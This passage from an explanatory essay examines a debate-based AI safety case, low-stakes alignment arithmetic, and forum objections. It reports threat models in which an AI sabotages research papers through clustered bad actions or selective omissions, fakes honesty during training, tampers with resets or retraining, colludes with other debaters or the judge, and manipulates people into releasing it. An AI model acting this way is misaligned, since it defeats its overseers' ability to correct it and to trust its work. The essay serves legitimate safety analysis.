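Both competitiveness assumptions can fail at either step. An obfuscated argument can make debate accept a false answer that M would reject. But M itself may reject a true answer that the system knows only from long experience and cannot argue for step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising. M may also accept a false answer that relies on an ambiguous word, as in the iceberg debate, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose the ambiguity.

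M also depends on the human judgments that go into it. Random mistakes should average out during training, but training rewards the proposer for exploiting systematic ones. Because a model simulates the human judge, the developer has to limit both the errors people make and the errors the model makes in imitating them. Trial debates in mathematics can reveal human errors, but people who judge proofs well may still judge research plans badly.

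Earlier trials may have made human oversight look better than it will be with stronger models. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed work that had seemed to show that simple oversight methods were effective. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgment as fast becoming the weakest part of oversight, partly because people working under time pressure make mistakes that the AI then learns in training.

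Buhl and colleagues chose technical AI research partly because they expected less systematic human bias there. But a year later, three of them co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which argues that alignment research, a closely related field, includes many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much more capable one. Breaking the question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones better.

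Bowkis and colleagues also give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail. They wrote in May 2026 that existing debate protocols could not combine such evidence satisfactorily. The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October allows related errors if the argument tolerates enough of them.

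Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that debaters might confront human judges with questions unlike any they had considered before, and that the judges might answer in confusion or need a long time for philosophical reflection. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, hoped that protocols could recognise such questions and report uncertainty. He compared this to using Newtonian physics without knowing relativity, but knowing the range of speeds and sizes over which people have tested it. He conceded that if AI advice were essential on many such questions, a system that declined to answer them would not be competitive with less careful systems.

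The developer also has to show that arguments are stable, and Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for this blank. They say instability makes the system less useful but does not cause false answers, because the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. Li and colleagues' protocol rejects unstable arguments outright, but a developer using prover-estimator debate would still need a rule for when to withhold an answer.

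### When 1% is good enough

Suppose the first three claims hold and 1% of the system's actions are bad. Over 10,000 actions, about 100 will be bad. If each bad action does 1 unit of harm and each good action does 1 unit of good, the developers end up with a net benefit of about 9,800 units.

Now suppose that any bad action causes an irreversible disaster. If errors are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster over 10,000 actions is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴. To keep the risk at 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. With β = 0.2, α + 2η could then be at most about 0.0000008. No experiment on debate has come close to measuring such small values.

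Paul Christiano defined the safer kind of setting in *Low stakes alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. Let h be the most harm one decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The setting is low-stakes if h × k is small compared with everything at stake.

If the training objective is perfect, continual retraining should keep the total loss relative to an aligned system on the order of hk√T over T decisions. Buhl and colleagues add a term for the errors that remain in debate, hε′T. With h = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.01, and leaving out constant factors, the first term averages 0.1 units of loss per decision over 10,000 decisions and only 0.001 over 100 million. The second stays at 0.01 per decision however long the system runs. Retraining lets the system adapt to new situations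 but does not remove mistakes that the judge rewards.

Christiano notes that the first term has been proved only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, though he expects something similar to hold there. He also warns that low-stakes situations can still be harmful, because things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues treat the remaining errors as if a skilled saboteur had chosen them. They argue that sabotaging a paper would take at least some number Z of bad actions in a single run, and that the agent is very unlikely to take that many.

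Suppose a run contains 500 actions and Z is 20. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of 20 or more bad actions is about 3 in 10 million. But the guarantee limits only the average error rate. An agent that took no bad actions in three runs out of four and 20 in the fourth would also have an error rate of 1%, and it could sabotage a quarter of its papers. The developer therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

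Resetting the data centre is supposed to keep bad actions from adding up across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, since the same model would make the decisions in each.

### Higher stakes

When one mistake can be disastrous, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third becomes much harder to defend, because a model that had only pretended to be honest during training could do irreversible damage before developers noticed its mistakes and corrected them through retraining.

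Among other ideas, Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate and further training on candidate actions before the system takes any of them. Generating many candidates might then reduce the expected harm further. They think this might be enough to rescue the third claim but would only partly help the fourth.

One hope is that research on exploration hacking will produce ways to find the contexts in which a model would behave badly. Developers could use those contexts to make training more like deployment. People may also make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, so that the remaining errors are harmless. That is plausible for honest mistakes, but a proposer trying to cause harm would look for severe cases where people still make mistakes.

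Buhl and colleagues suggest that the original safety case could still be valuable if early, contained systems did the research needed to align their successors. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that this research will be used to decide whether the next system is safe. If an error in the research makes a dangerous system look safe, developers may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake. A single false paper could therefore be disastrous even if the system that wrote it stayed contained, so the low-stakes claim depends heavily on how such papers are checked.

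### Manipulation and collusion

One commenter on the forum version expected the system to escape its restrictions, and suggested that the debaters, the simulated judge or all three together might persuade a person to let them out. The commenter also thought two superhuman debaters were more likely to compete at manipulating the judge than to explain subtle truths to it.

Marie Davidsen Buhl (Marie_DB) agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch and added that the agent might tamper with its retraining. She was unsure whether honesty would beat manipulation, but thought that debating one subclaim at a time would help, because a debater can then lose over a single manipulative move instead of hiding it among many other claims.

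They disagreed partly about how AI will develop. The commenter expected little time between AI capable enough to help with alignment and radically superhuman AI. Buhl was more optimistic that there would be a period when other security measures could prevent escapes while debate caught subtler sabotage of research.

Others worried about collusion. A challenger that deliberately ignores a flaw to help the proposer gives up a debate it could have won. Buhl replied that an exploration guarantee would therefore provide some evidence against collusion between the debaters, although nobody yet knows how to obtain such a guarantee. The sketch contains little about collusion between the debaters and the judge, but Buhl suggested that the judge could be a much weaker model, perhaps too weak for exploration hacking.

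Her reply covers collusion that reduces a debater's reward in the game, but not Cohen's fear that debaters might get their reward some other way. To guard against that, the developer has to rely on the security of the data centre and the people who run it.

### Correct answers with harmful effects

A system that always answers correctly may still have many correct answers to choose from. *Unexploitable search*, a related forum post from UK AISI, considers an AI that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but consistently leaves out problems the researchers have overlooked. Each answer is correct, but the omissions together could sabotage their work. Holland and colleagues showed in 2026 that a correct verdict does not control what else a debate conveys to the judge.

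The post proposes another zero-sum game, in which a second player tries to predict what kind of harmful answer the AI will give and to find a harmless answer that is about equally good. The AI does best by choosing unpredictably among good answers, which makes it harder for the AI to pursue a hidden aim across many questions.

A commenter objected that the example of missing advice did not need a new game. A challenger could win by pointing out the omission, provided people would then recognise it. That leaves cases in which people could not recognise the harm even after the best explanation, so a challenger could not demonstrate it to the judge.
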